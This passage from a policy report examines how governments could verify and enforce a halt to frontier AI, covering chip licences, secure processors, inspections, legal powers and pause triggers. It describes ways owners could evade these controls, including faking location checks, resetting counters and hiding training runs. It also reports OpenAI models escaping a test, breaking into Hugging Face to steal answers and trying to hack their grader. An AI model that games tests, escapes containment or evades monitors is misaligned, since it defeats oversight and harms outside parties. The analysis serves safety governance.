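One such mechanism is an operating licence that runs out. The manufacturer would give each chip a unique identity and a way to verify the licensing authority's digital signature. The authority would send the owner a signed file stating which chip it was for and how much work that chip could do. When the owner loaded the file, the chip would check the signature and add the allowance to a counter that the owner could not reset. The counter would fall as the chip worked, and at zero the chip would stop or slow drastically until the owner loaded a new licence.

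Counting operations avoids the need for a clock, which an owner might turn back. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so an allowance of 2.6 × 10²¹ would last thirty days.

To halt AI, the authority would stop issuing licences, but each chip would keep working until its current licence ran out. A cluster of 100,000 H100s with full thirty-day licences could perform another 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, 260 times as many as MIRI's draft treaty allows for a training run. Even with one-day licences, the cluster could perform more than eight times as many as the treaty allows. Shorter licences would make accidents more serious, because a fault at the authority could quickly disable AI systems in hospitals and banks. Licences would therefore work better as a way to stop owners who ignored an order to halt than as a replacement for the order.

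No government yet requires licences to operate advanced chips. Foster told Reuters that he wanted to keep chips from starting up if they lacked a proper licence under export controls. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year to require operating licences. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could not enforce one, because it only reads data from chips and can't turn them off.

#### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

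A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is meant to distinguish between training a new model and running an old one, which an operating licence of this kind does not do. It would place a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, and route the chip's data through the processor. Baker and colleagues classify FlexHEGs as network taps, though they could also block data.

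Suppose governments agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They would write the rule as software for the secure processors. The processors in a cluster would jointly count the operations in each training run, and when a run reached the limit, they would stop passing its data between chips. The run could not continue, but the same chips could go on serving customers.

The guarantee is "flexible" because governments could change the rules without changing the hardware. The secure processors would accept a new rule only if every party whose approval the agreement required had signed it. Governments could therefore install the devices while still arguing about what should trigger a halt, and add the halt rule later.

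This works only if the secure processor can recognise training, which a developer might hide by splitting a large run into several small ones or disguising the code. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need a way to confirm, from the data passing between chips, that a cluster ran only the declared work. They think engineers could add some taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chip.

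### Following a hidden training run

If a company in a country that had agreed to a halt secretly trained a new model on 4,000 H100s for ninety days, the training run would use about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, thirty times the limit in MIRI's draft.

Suppose first that the company uses a declared data centre and reports that the chips are answering customers' questions. If the chips kept secure activity records, inspectors would see that the chips were running training software. Network taps would probably reveal the training too, because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange updates, whereas chips that answer questions work in smaller groups and their traffic rises and falls with demand. Power meters might also show steady use through the night. The company could invent customer questions to account for the power, but it would have to produce answers that inspectors could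 reproduce on their own cluster.

If all three technical layers worked as intended, the company would have to evade every one of them for three months. With the technology of late 2026, it might manage that, and inspectors would have to rely on someone telling them.

Now suppose the company puts smuggled chips in an undeclared warehouse, where nobody has installed taps or power meters. If the chips had operating licences, they would stop when their allowances ran out. If they had only location checks, they would not respond to them, and the authorities would know that 4,000 chips were missing but not where they were. Older chips might have neither feature. Intelligence agencies could look for a building that used about 6 megawatts without an obvious reason, though many factories use that much.

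The staff would be the other weak point. For illustration, if fifty people knew about the run and each had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64 percent. If the company chose its staff carefully enough to cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, that would fall to 5 percent. Much therefore depends on whether a government can find enough loyal experts. Interviews might help if inspectors noticed that several well-known researchers had changed jobs and could not explain their new work.

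A much smaller training run might escape all six layers. Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, far above the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. A treaty with limits that low would need other ways to find small clusters, especially if training became cheaper.

### The legal power to order a stop

A halt also requires someone with the authority to order it. American officials have substantial power over chip exports. The Commerce Department can restrict them and audit buyers, and one of the bills headed for the defence package would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell models for at least 18 months.

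The department's power over how people use chips is less secure. It has issued rules on foreign customers who use advanced chips over the internet, and Nvidia supports a law that would explicitly authorize those rules. Neither the export controls nor the remote-access rules would stop an American company from training a model on its own chips in Texas.

The bills that would give officials the power to stop AI, including Sanders and Casar's ban and the proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down individual models, have not become law. A president might try to use emergency powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, but companies could challenge the order in court. Unless a judge ordered them to stop in the meantime, they could keep training during the case, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s can pass MIRI's proposed limit on training compute in less than three hours.

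Congress could settle many of the details of a halt in advance by passing a law, which would require no new hardware. The law would specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, and whether the order covers research and the running of existing models. It would also need to bind the owners of data centres, because many developers rent their chips, and to set out how companies could appeal and when the halt would end.

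### Kill switches for AI agents

Software companies sell "kill switches" for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. If an agent starts deleting files or sending money to strangers, its owner can use the switch to end the program and cancel its passwords. A switch can stop one agent or all the agents that one organisation runs.

Unlike a kill switch, MIRI's off switch would stop the development of more capable AI and leave most existing agents running. A kill switch might have ended the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face sooner, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from starting to train a more capable model the next day.

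Governments may also need to shut down running systems in an emergency. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis think this would be fairly straightforward if the AI were confined to known data centres. They are not sure anyone could stop an AI that had copied itself onto personal computers around the world. As last resorts, they suggest researching options such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

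A register of chips would help with both jobs, because officials could use it to identify which buildings to disconnect. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis describe one plan, called "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments act only after AI has done substantial harm. The governments first deal with the emergency and then start monitoring the world's AI chips.

### Could owners tamper with the controls?

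People who own a chip can study it in private for as long as they like. They might extract its secret key and put it in another device near the landmark server. That device would then answer location checks while the chip worked elsewhere. They might also reset the licence counter or feed false readings to a power meter. A government could do all this with more money and expertise than any smuggler. It might also suspect that a foreign manufacturer had built secret access into the chips.

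Baker and colleagues call the security challenges for features inside chips "severe" and warn that governments may have to replace insecure chips. For the off-chip devices, they propose that both sides vet the equipment and that engineers design tamper-proof cases for the servers. They also want outside experts to attack the designs before anyone relies on them.

Cheating on a large scale is harder than defeating one chip. If an owner had to open every case by hand, altering 4,000 chips would take time and a large staff, and inspectors who checked a random 100 would almost certainly find a broken seal. But a software flaw could let an owner alter all 4,000 at once without opening a case. Random inspections would do little against this, so governments would need the other layers.

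The objection is strong against any plan that relies on one clever device, but weaker against cruder methods. Inspectors can count chips, disconnect cables and check whether a data centre is drawing power, all without trusting the chips. However, people would lose more of the benefits of existing AI. Better hardware would reduce that loss and make a halt easier to accept, but even without it, governments could carry out a crude halt in the data centres they know about.

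### Who would control the controls?

Equipment that can stop dangerous AI can also be used to spy on competitors, punish critics or cripple another country's economy. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis acknowledge that their measures would be a "significant expansion" of governments' authority over AI.

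Some parts are less dangerous than others. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it is doing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says timed location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That is a fair description of the signal itself, but a government that collected the results would still learn where its rivals kept their chips. Network taps are more intrusive because they copy the data that passes between chips.

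Baker and colleagues would limit the system to very large projects, keep the data confidential during analysis, and restrict what taps and sensors can record. They are especially cautious about devices that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

The rules for that approval determine who can impose or block a halt. If each chip needed a new licence every month, signed by both the United States and China, either country could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each country could keep its own chips running, and neither could enforce a halt on the other. Governments could instead let chips run by default and stop them only on a joint command, but then either country could block a halt. Adding more countries and requiring a majority would make abuse by one of them harder, though the United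 States and China might not accept being outvoted.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis reply that waiting could lead to more intrusion, because governments might have to monitor personal computers too once dangerous models had spread. Their argument is persuasive for people who think such models are likely. Someone who doubts that they will ever exist would gain very little from accepting new powers of surveillance and control, and would have reason to support chip registers and inspections but oppose any device that can shut chips down remotely.

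## Who would build the means first, and what would trigger a halt?

Congress is considering chip tracking to keep advanced chips out of China, not to prepare for a halt. Somebody would still have to adapt such tools, build the missing ones and decide beforehand which warning would justify using them.

Most plans for deciding in advance rely on if-then commitments, promises to take a specified step if a specified danger appears. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers recommended them in *Science* in 2024, according to an essay in *Time*. They wanted the commitments to take effect when someone found "red-line capabilities" in a frontier AI system.

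*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that companies should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. The survey statement did not define "sufficiently".

A conditional halt has some political advantages over an immediate one. No company has to give up anything it is doing today, and people who doubt that AI is dangerous can still agree not to build a system that proves dangerous. Support for a long halt might also grow as the evidence became clearer. But a conditional halt is more complicated than a ban on large training runs, and it gives companies a reason to influence the tests that would trigger it.

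### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The most developed plan of this kind comes from Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that had outlined the idea in *Time* a few months earlier. The proposed treaty would need to include at least the United States and China, and would ideally cover military as well as commercial AI.

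The conditional treaty starts with a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and revise it as algorithms improved. Earlier proposals for international agreements put it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The conditional treaty would require an audit of any model above the threshold, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would ban new models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

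The institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during its development, with partial or full access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check whether the developer protected its models from theft and managed risks properly. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each used.

If the institutes determined that a model posed an "unacceptable risk", the countries in the treaty would have to make its developer pause. The risk could come from loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse.

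Scholefield and colleagues say the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they also call for a pause if the institutes determine that it does. These two standards could lead to opposite results when the institutes cannot establish either, which would often be the case. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty could halt most frontier development as soon as it took effect if developers have to prove safety, but work on a model that nobody understands could continue if the institutes have to prove danger.

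The essay in Time leaned towards requiring developers to show, before building more general AI, that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, or one in 50,000. It described this as the level society accepts for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from the failure rates of its pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, so a regulator who took the number literally would probably have to stop every frontier developer today.

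The treaty outline also has no rule for disagreements between institutes. If the American institute cleared an American model and the Chinese institute called it unacceptable, the United States could say no finding existed. The outline doesn't specify what would end a pause either, though a developer could presumably resume once the institutes were satisfied.

Governments could build some of the means to halt AI before any treaty. Scholefield and colleagues think countries could soon require security audits, customer checks by cloud companies and reports of harmful incidents. They want incident reports partly because people may act only after seeing concrete harm. The reports could therefore help create the political support a treaty needs.

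### A one-month pause and a convention

Another proposal would start with the United States alone. The government would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on AI and on the problems that rapid progress would bring, such as new weapons, automated armies and claims to resources in space.

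A panel of experts would decide whether the explosion had begun, using test results, investment figures and economic statistics as guidelines. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and did not try to steal American models.

| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | One-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Countries needed | At least the United States and China | The United States |
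| Finding that starts the pause | A model poses an unacceptable risk | An intelligence explosion has begun |
| Who makes the finding | AI safety institutes | A panel of experts |
| What stops | Development of that model | Frontier development in the United States |
| Length | Not specified | One month, which the convention could extend |

The one-month pause could be ready much sooner, because it doesn't depend on another country's consent or new hardware. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, as MIRI estimates, the United States would give up only about a sixth of its lead. A longer pause would give up more of the lead and would need the same verification as any other international halt.

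A month is also very little time to negotiate treaties on so many subjects. Supporters reply that governments would do much of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with a new constitution, and that delegates would have better AI to help them. They admit that the plan would work badly if the explosion took only days or weeks, because the explosion might be over before the panel finished meeting.

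The panel could also declare an explosion that wasn't happening. AI might pass the agreed tests while the economy carried on much as before. That mistake would mean a month's delay, which is minor compared with an open-ended halt, but the public might take the next declaration less seriously.

### Anthropic's offer to stop if others do

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic's research institute set out what the company would do. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. People still chose the company's research directions, but its AI model, Claude, had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May.

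Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. They said that if developers could check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

To "expect" something is weaker than to promise it, and neither condition has been met. Developers in several countries would have to stop, and each would need to know that the others had. Favaro and Clark think hiding a training run is far easier than hiding a missile silo. They say verification for treaties such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long". Anthropic said it would research the necessary systems and bring companies and governments together to discuss them.

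Favaro and Clark acknowledge that Anthropic could pause on its own immediately, but they think this would mainly change which company was in front. They also say a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they don't propose answers.

Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before. Quartz cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had already backed away from an internal pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. Anthropic attributed this to a political climate that favoured national competitiveness over precaution.

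Willison (2026) quotes a post in which the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a rule that would not depend on rivals. The company with the best model would stop using it for frontier research but give everyone else access to it. Howard claimed that the frontier would then stand still "by definition". That seems wrong, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to the rival, but the frontier would have moved. Howard was arguing that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its stated fears, and he doesn't want to slow AI down.

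### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published the Pacing the Frontier statement. Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

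They ask only that the US government support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down now, and they don't say what would justify slowing down later.

The statement had 1,134 signatories by the end of the first day, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter signed anonymously. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

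By one signature count in Mowshowitz's post, only about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's signed the statement. But the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Elon Musk's xAI was absent.

The signatories want different things from the tools. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might "urgently" need an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban in the near future. Another OpenAI employee signed but promised to fight any permanent pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI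 Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause.

Such a broad group probably could not have agreed on a trigger. Mowshowitz considers the vagueness deliberate and wise, because people could support preparation without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it badly understated the danger. He objected that phrases like "security measures" make superintelligence sound like a problem that ordinary methods can handle.

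The statement leaves it to governments to build the means for a halt. Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement a week later in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). His endorsement doesn't fund verification research or assign it to any agency. Until someone does both, the signatories' companies can support verification tools in principle and continue developing AI at full speed.

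### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement he had signed and called for a slowdown now. He argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

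Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

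1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

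Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gave three reasons for opposing any stop or pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely.

The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a halt by the United States alone, but much weaker against one that China joined and inspectors could verify. Amodei himself wants to negotiate with China about pacing. The benefits of AI are a reason against any long halt, though people could keep using existing models under a plan like MIRI's.

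The most important disagreement is about whether companies can build advanced AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that they can more than he argues for it. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. That is also an if-then commitment, but only Anthropic would judge whether the condition had been met.

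#### The waiting period

The November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a version of the speed limit. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), who writes an AI newsletter, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

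In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that 14 days was so short it left him nearly speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down when he should stop.

Häggström supposes that once AI was improving itself, it would need six more generations to become extremely dangerous. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

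In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and, in Karpf's view, winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A slowdown that preserved current positions would benefit the leader. That is a reason for someone outside the company to set the pace, though a slowdown may still be a good idea.

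### What could set off a halt?

The waiting period is easier to trigger than most proposed halts because everyone at the company knows when a model has finished training, whereas a trigger for a longer halt has to detect danger.

#### A measured capability

Governments can write down a capability threshold in advance. For example, they could agree to halt when an AI system can complete software projects that would take a skilled person a week. Developers would know what would trigger a halt, and governments would have less room to invent excuses once a system reached the threshold.

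But a test of what a model can do might reveal the danger too late. Nolan reports that in July, two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. If OpenAI had promised to halt once a model could break into another company, the halt would have begun only after a model had already broken into one.

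Governments could set the trigger for a halt well below the dangerous level and test models during training. Anthropic reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a trigger at half the dangerous length would give about four months' warning, and one at a quarter would give about eight. The warning would be shorter if progress sped up.

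The tests also have to keep up with the models. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, found that one of Anthropic's models could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. A trigger set at 40 hours would have been useless until somebody wrote harder tasks. Scores can also be unreliable. A small change in a question's wording can affect the result, and in July the OpenAI agents tried to hack the system that graded them.

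A capability trigger can also cause a false alarm. Suppose governments agreed to halt when a model could answer expert questions about dangerous viruses. A model might pass that test and still be unable to help a beginner make a virus, because laboratory work takes practical skills that a written test doesn't measure. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a proposal by Luca Righetti for getting more convincing evidence. Researchers would randomly assign non-experts to work with or without AI and compare how far each group got towards making a weapon, though a real experiment would need a harmless substitute. If the AI group did much better, few officials could dismiss the result. But companies could train the next model while the experiment ran, so governments that insist on strong evidence will have fewer false alarms but will more often get their warnings late.

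A compute threshold can be applied before training begins, but it measures the size of a training run, not how dangerous the resulting model is. That makes it a poor trigger for a worldwide halt but a good one for an audit, which is how the conditional treaty uses it.

#### An incident

If the trigger for a halt is an incident, nobody has to rely on a forecast, and the public can understand what happened. After the summer's break-ins, the sponsors of three state AI laws called AI agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

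People can still dispute what an incident means. Outside experts suspected that the Hugging Face break-in had reached the "critical" level, at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause, but OpenAI did not confirm this. It said it had shut down and encrypted the more advanced of the two models, an internal prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. According to Mowshowitz, Altman later said on a podcast that the company had at least partly paused to deal with the problem. But OpenAI had written the rule, held most of the evidence and would have had to pause if it found that the rule applied, and nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question.

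A treaty could give that authority to an inspector and define the incident more precisely, for example as any case in which an AI system breaks into an outside company's computers without being told to. A strict definition would have covered the July break-in, but it might also halt the whole industry over one company's badly configured test. If governments waited for deaths or billions of dollars in damage, they would have fewer disputes about whether to halt, but they might have no time left to respond.

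#### An expert judgement

Experts can disregard a test that a model has learned to cheat on and respond to a danger that no written rule anticipated. This is why both the conditional treaty and the one-month pause leave the final decision to people.

Experts disagree so much that anyone who could choose the panel could largely choose the verdict. Soares describes some who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and others who put it above 90 percent. Officials who wanted to keep ahead of China would have a reason to appoint optimists, and people who already favour a halt would have one to appoint pessimists.

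A combined rule might work better. A test result or a defined incident would automatically start a short pause, which would lapse after a month unless the panel confirmed it. A false alarm would then pause work for a month, and a divided panel could not prevent the halt from starting. The automatic pause would resemble the thirty-day emergency power in MIRI's draft treaty.

### Is "if others stop too" a trigger?

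Suppose Anthropic promises to stop if OpenAI stops, and OpenAI promises to stop if Anthropic does. Both companies would keep their promises whether they both stopped or both kept racing, so something else has to determine which happens.

The condition "if others stop too" also doesn't depend on danger. AI could become far more dangerous without either company having to act, and the companies could stop together when there was no danger. The condition specifies who has to take part in a halt, but the companies still need a trigger for starting one.

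It matters whether the companies would really stop if their rivals did. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing whatever the others do, so Anthropic would keep going even if all its rivals stopped. Anthropic's statement implies instead that it would prefer a general halt to a race, but would prefer a race to stopping alone. Companies with those preferences need only assurance that the others have stopped, which good verification could provide. If they would rather cheat, verification has to catch them early enough for others to respond, and governments need penalties large enough to deter cheating.

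In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI made an older conditional promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This is more like a trigger, because it refers to an event in the outside world. But OpenAI would have to declare that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, and a company is unlikely to say that about its main competitor.

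Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of countries have ratified them, so a country can sign early without being bound alone. AI companies could do the same with a pledge that bound nobody until OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all signed. After that, all four would have to stop if an agreed test result or incident occurred. They would probably need the government's help, because competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. Chinese companies could continue unless their own government joined.

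## How long would it take to be able to stop?

If the law already allowed it, a government could probably order its own AI companies to stop within days. By most published estimates, rival governments that wanted to check on each other would need several years to prepare. They would have to finish research on checking devices, manufacture them, install them in data centres and negotiate an agreement on their use.

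### The published estimates

The most detailed list of mechanisms is in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which MIRI finished in November 2024 and released the following June. They estimated how long each mechanism would take to design and put into use if governments were as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged which kinds of agreement states could verify immediately and which after five years of serious work.

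The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a forecast for secure chips in January 2024. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article from early 2026, combines that forecast with estimates of how long installation would take.

| Component | Stage | Time | Source | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of known data centres | Use | Could start at once | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Owners let inspectors in |
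| Register of chips and their owners | Set-up | Under 1 year † | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Post-9/11 political will |
| Operating licences for existing chips | Research and use | 1–3 years † | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Same; cameras or seals deter tampering |
| Location checks by signal delay | Research and use | 2–4 years † | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Same; owners can't extract the chips' keys |
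| Secure processor and case for existing chips | Mostly research | 1–3 years † | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Post-9/11 political will |
| Fitting such devices in data centres | Installation | 2–4 years † | FlexHEG report cited in *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | No problems fitting them to existing servers |
| New chips with stronger security | Research, manufacture and installation | 2–5 years † | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Post-9/11 political will |
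| Chips that withstand attack by a government | Research | 4–8 years † | CNAS, January 2024, cited in *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Chip companies lead the work |
| Replacing the chips in major data centres | Manufacture and installation | 3–5 years | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, 2026 | Time to make that much computing capacity again |
| Inference-only chips | Research | At least 2 years † | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Such chips prove possible; mass production takes longer |
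| Checking what data centres compute | All technical stages | "A few years"; rated possible after 5 † | Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Serious effort; governments keep their secrets |
| American–Chinese treaty | Negotiation | Feasible before 2030 † | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, 2026 | None stated |

A dagger marks each estimate that rests on judgement alone, as nearly all of them do. Nobody has fitted tamper-proof devices to the world's AI chips before, so forecasters have no earlier project to measure. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their figures and call their assumptions about political will and staffing "very optimistic".

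Some of the work needs to start well before anyone wants to use it. Scher and Thiergart list six such tasks:

- developing FlexHEGs, the secure processors that would sit beside AI chips and enforce agreed rules
- building a data centre that rival governments both trust, where inspectors could rerun samples of each other's work
- finding existing chips and gathering them in fewer places
- doing the same for the factories and suppliers that make new ones
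- developing inference-only chips
- protecting finished models from theft

Two of these have no numerical estimate but could take longer than most items in the table. A trusted data centre would need chips that neither side suspected of containing a back door. Nvidia, TSMC and several other companies contribute parts, and any of them could have added one. Scher and Thiergart think settling this might take years of joint work. Security strong enough to keep the most capable governments from stealing a model could also take many years. Without it, inspectors who watched one data centre could not be sure the same model wasn't running in another.

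### Why the forecasts for secure chips disagree

Scher and Thiergart estimate that new chips with strong security would take two to five years, including the time for them to spread through the world's supply. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates 6 to 12 years for the most secure kind. It subtracts about a year from the CNAS forecast to account for progress since 2024, leaving three to seven years of development, and then adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres. By this estimate, governments that started in early 2026 would finish between about 2032 and 2037.

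The forecasts differ partly because they assume different levels of political will. Scher and Thiergart assume an emergency in which governments can easily find thousands of people to do the work. The longer forecast assumes generous funding and help from chip companies, but otherwise fairly normal conditions.

The two forecasts also have different endpoints. New chips can make up most of the world's computing power long before anyone has replaced the old ones. If total computing power doubled every year, chips made after the changeover would supply half of it after one year and seven-eighths after three. But the old chips would all still exist, and a country that wanted to cheat could collect them. Governments would have to refit, monitor or scrap the old chips to be confident in a halt.

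A less ambitious plan would be quicker. Governments could fit existing chips with devices that reveal tampering but don't prevent it, and periodically send inspectors to look for broken seals. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that this would take three to eight years in total. Simple changes to the chips' built-in software would take only months, but a government that owned the chips could probably bypass those changes.

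### How much of the work has been done

The lead time for chips that can resist a government starts when people begin serious work on them, and not much of that work has happened. The chips may therefore arrive later than 2028 to 2032, the range a reader might take from the CNAS forecast today.

Scher and Thiergart put FlexHEGs, for example, in a middle category of difficulty, for projects that up to 200 experts could probably complete in a year. In November 2024 two funders, one of them the Future of Life Institute, gave FlexHEG projects about $4 million. At $250,000 a person, that would pay 16 experts for a year. Engineers demonstrated an early prototype the same month, but according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* no FlexHEG project was active by early 2026, though a few start-ups were working on tamper-resistant cases for servers. The article attributes the lack of projects to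 weak commercial demand, since the research is expensive and brings in little revenue.

Location checks are further along, because export controls gave the American government and Nvidia a reason to work on them. These checks help find chips but don't help verify what the chips are doing.

Harack and colleagues' estimate has the same condition. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable if governments adopted them immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. If that effort began in January 2027, it would run until the end of 2031. Even then, they rate agreements to detect and respond to computing emergencies only as "maybe" verifiable.

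Their estimate is cautious in another respect, because they assume that a developer can split training between many small data centres without losing much efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that an agreement may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. A treaty that left out military computing could be ready sooner, but each side would worry about what the other was training in its military data centres.

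AI might shorten the research. AI systems already write most of the code at some frontier companies, and they could help engineers design a secure processor and search it for flaws. They would speed up factories and negotiations much less. They could also help a cheating government find the flaws first. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI.

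### Which stages can overlap

Governments don't have to finish one stage before starting the next. Engineers can develop devices while diplomats negotiate, and officials can build a chip register while both are at work. But neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's equipment into its data centres before they have an agreement. As a rough rule,

time to a verified international halt = the longer of research and negotiation + time to make and install the devices.

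Suppose research takes two years, negotiation four, and production and installation three. If research and negotiation start together, the total is seven years. If diplomats wait for the engineers to finish, it is nine. Each country could also start installing devices at home as soon as the designs were ready, which would cut the total to about five years. This would work only if each side had vetted the other's designs first. Otherwise, one side might refuse to trust the other's equipment, and installation would have to start again.

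For devices added to existing chips, installation looks like the longest technical stage, at two to four years compared with one to three for research. Producing the devices, having both sides inspect them and taking servers out of service would probably take longer than the refitting work itself. A million chips fill about 125,000 eight-chip servers, which 100 technicians could refit in 125 working days if each refitted ten a day.

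Nvidia releases a new data-centre chip design every one to two years, so a security feature that missed one design would have to wait for the next.

Negotiation is the hardest stage to predict. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in November 1981 and signed a treaty in December 1987, with a break of more than a year in between. If an AI treaty also took about six years to negotiate, and installation took another two to four, the total would be eight to ten years.

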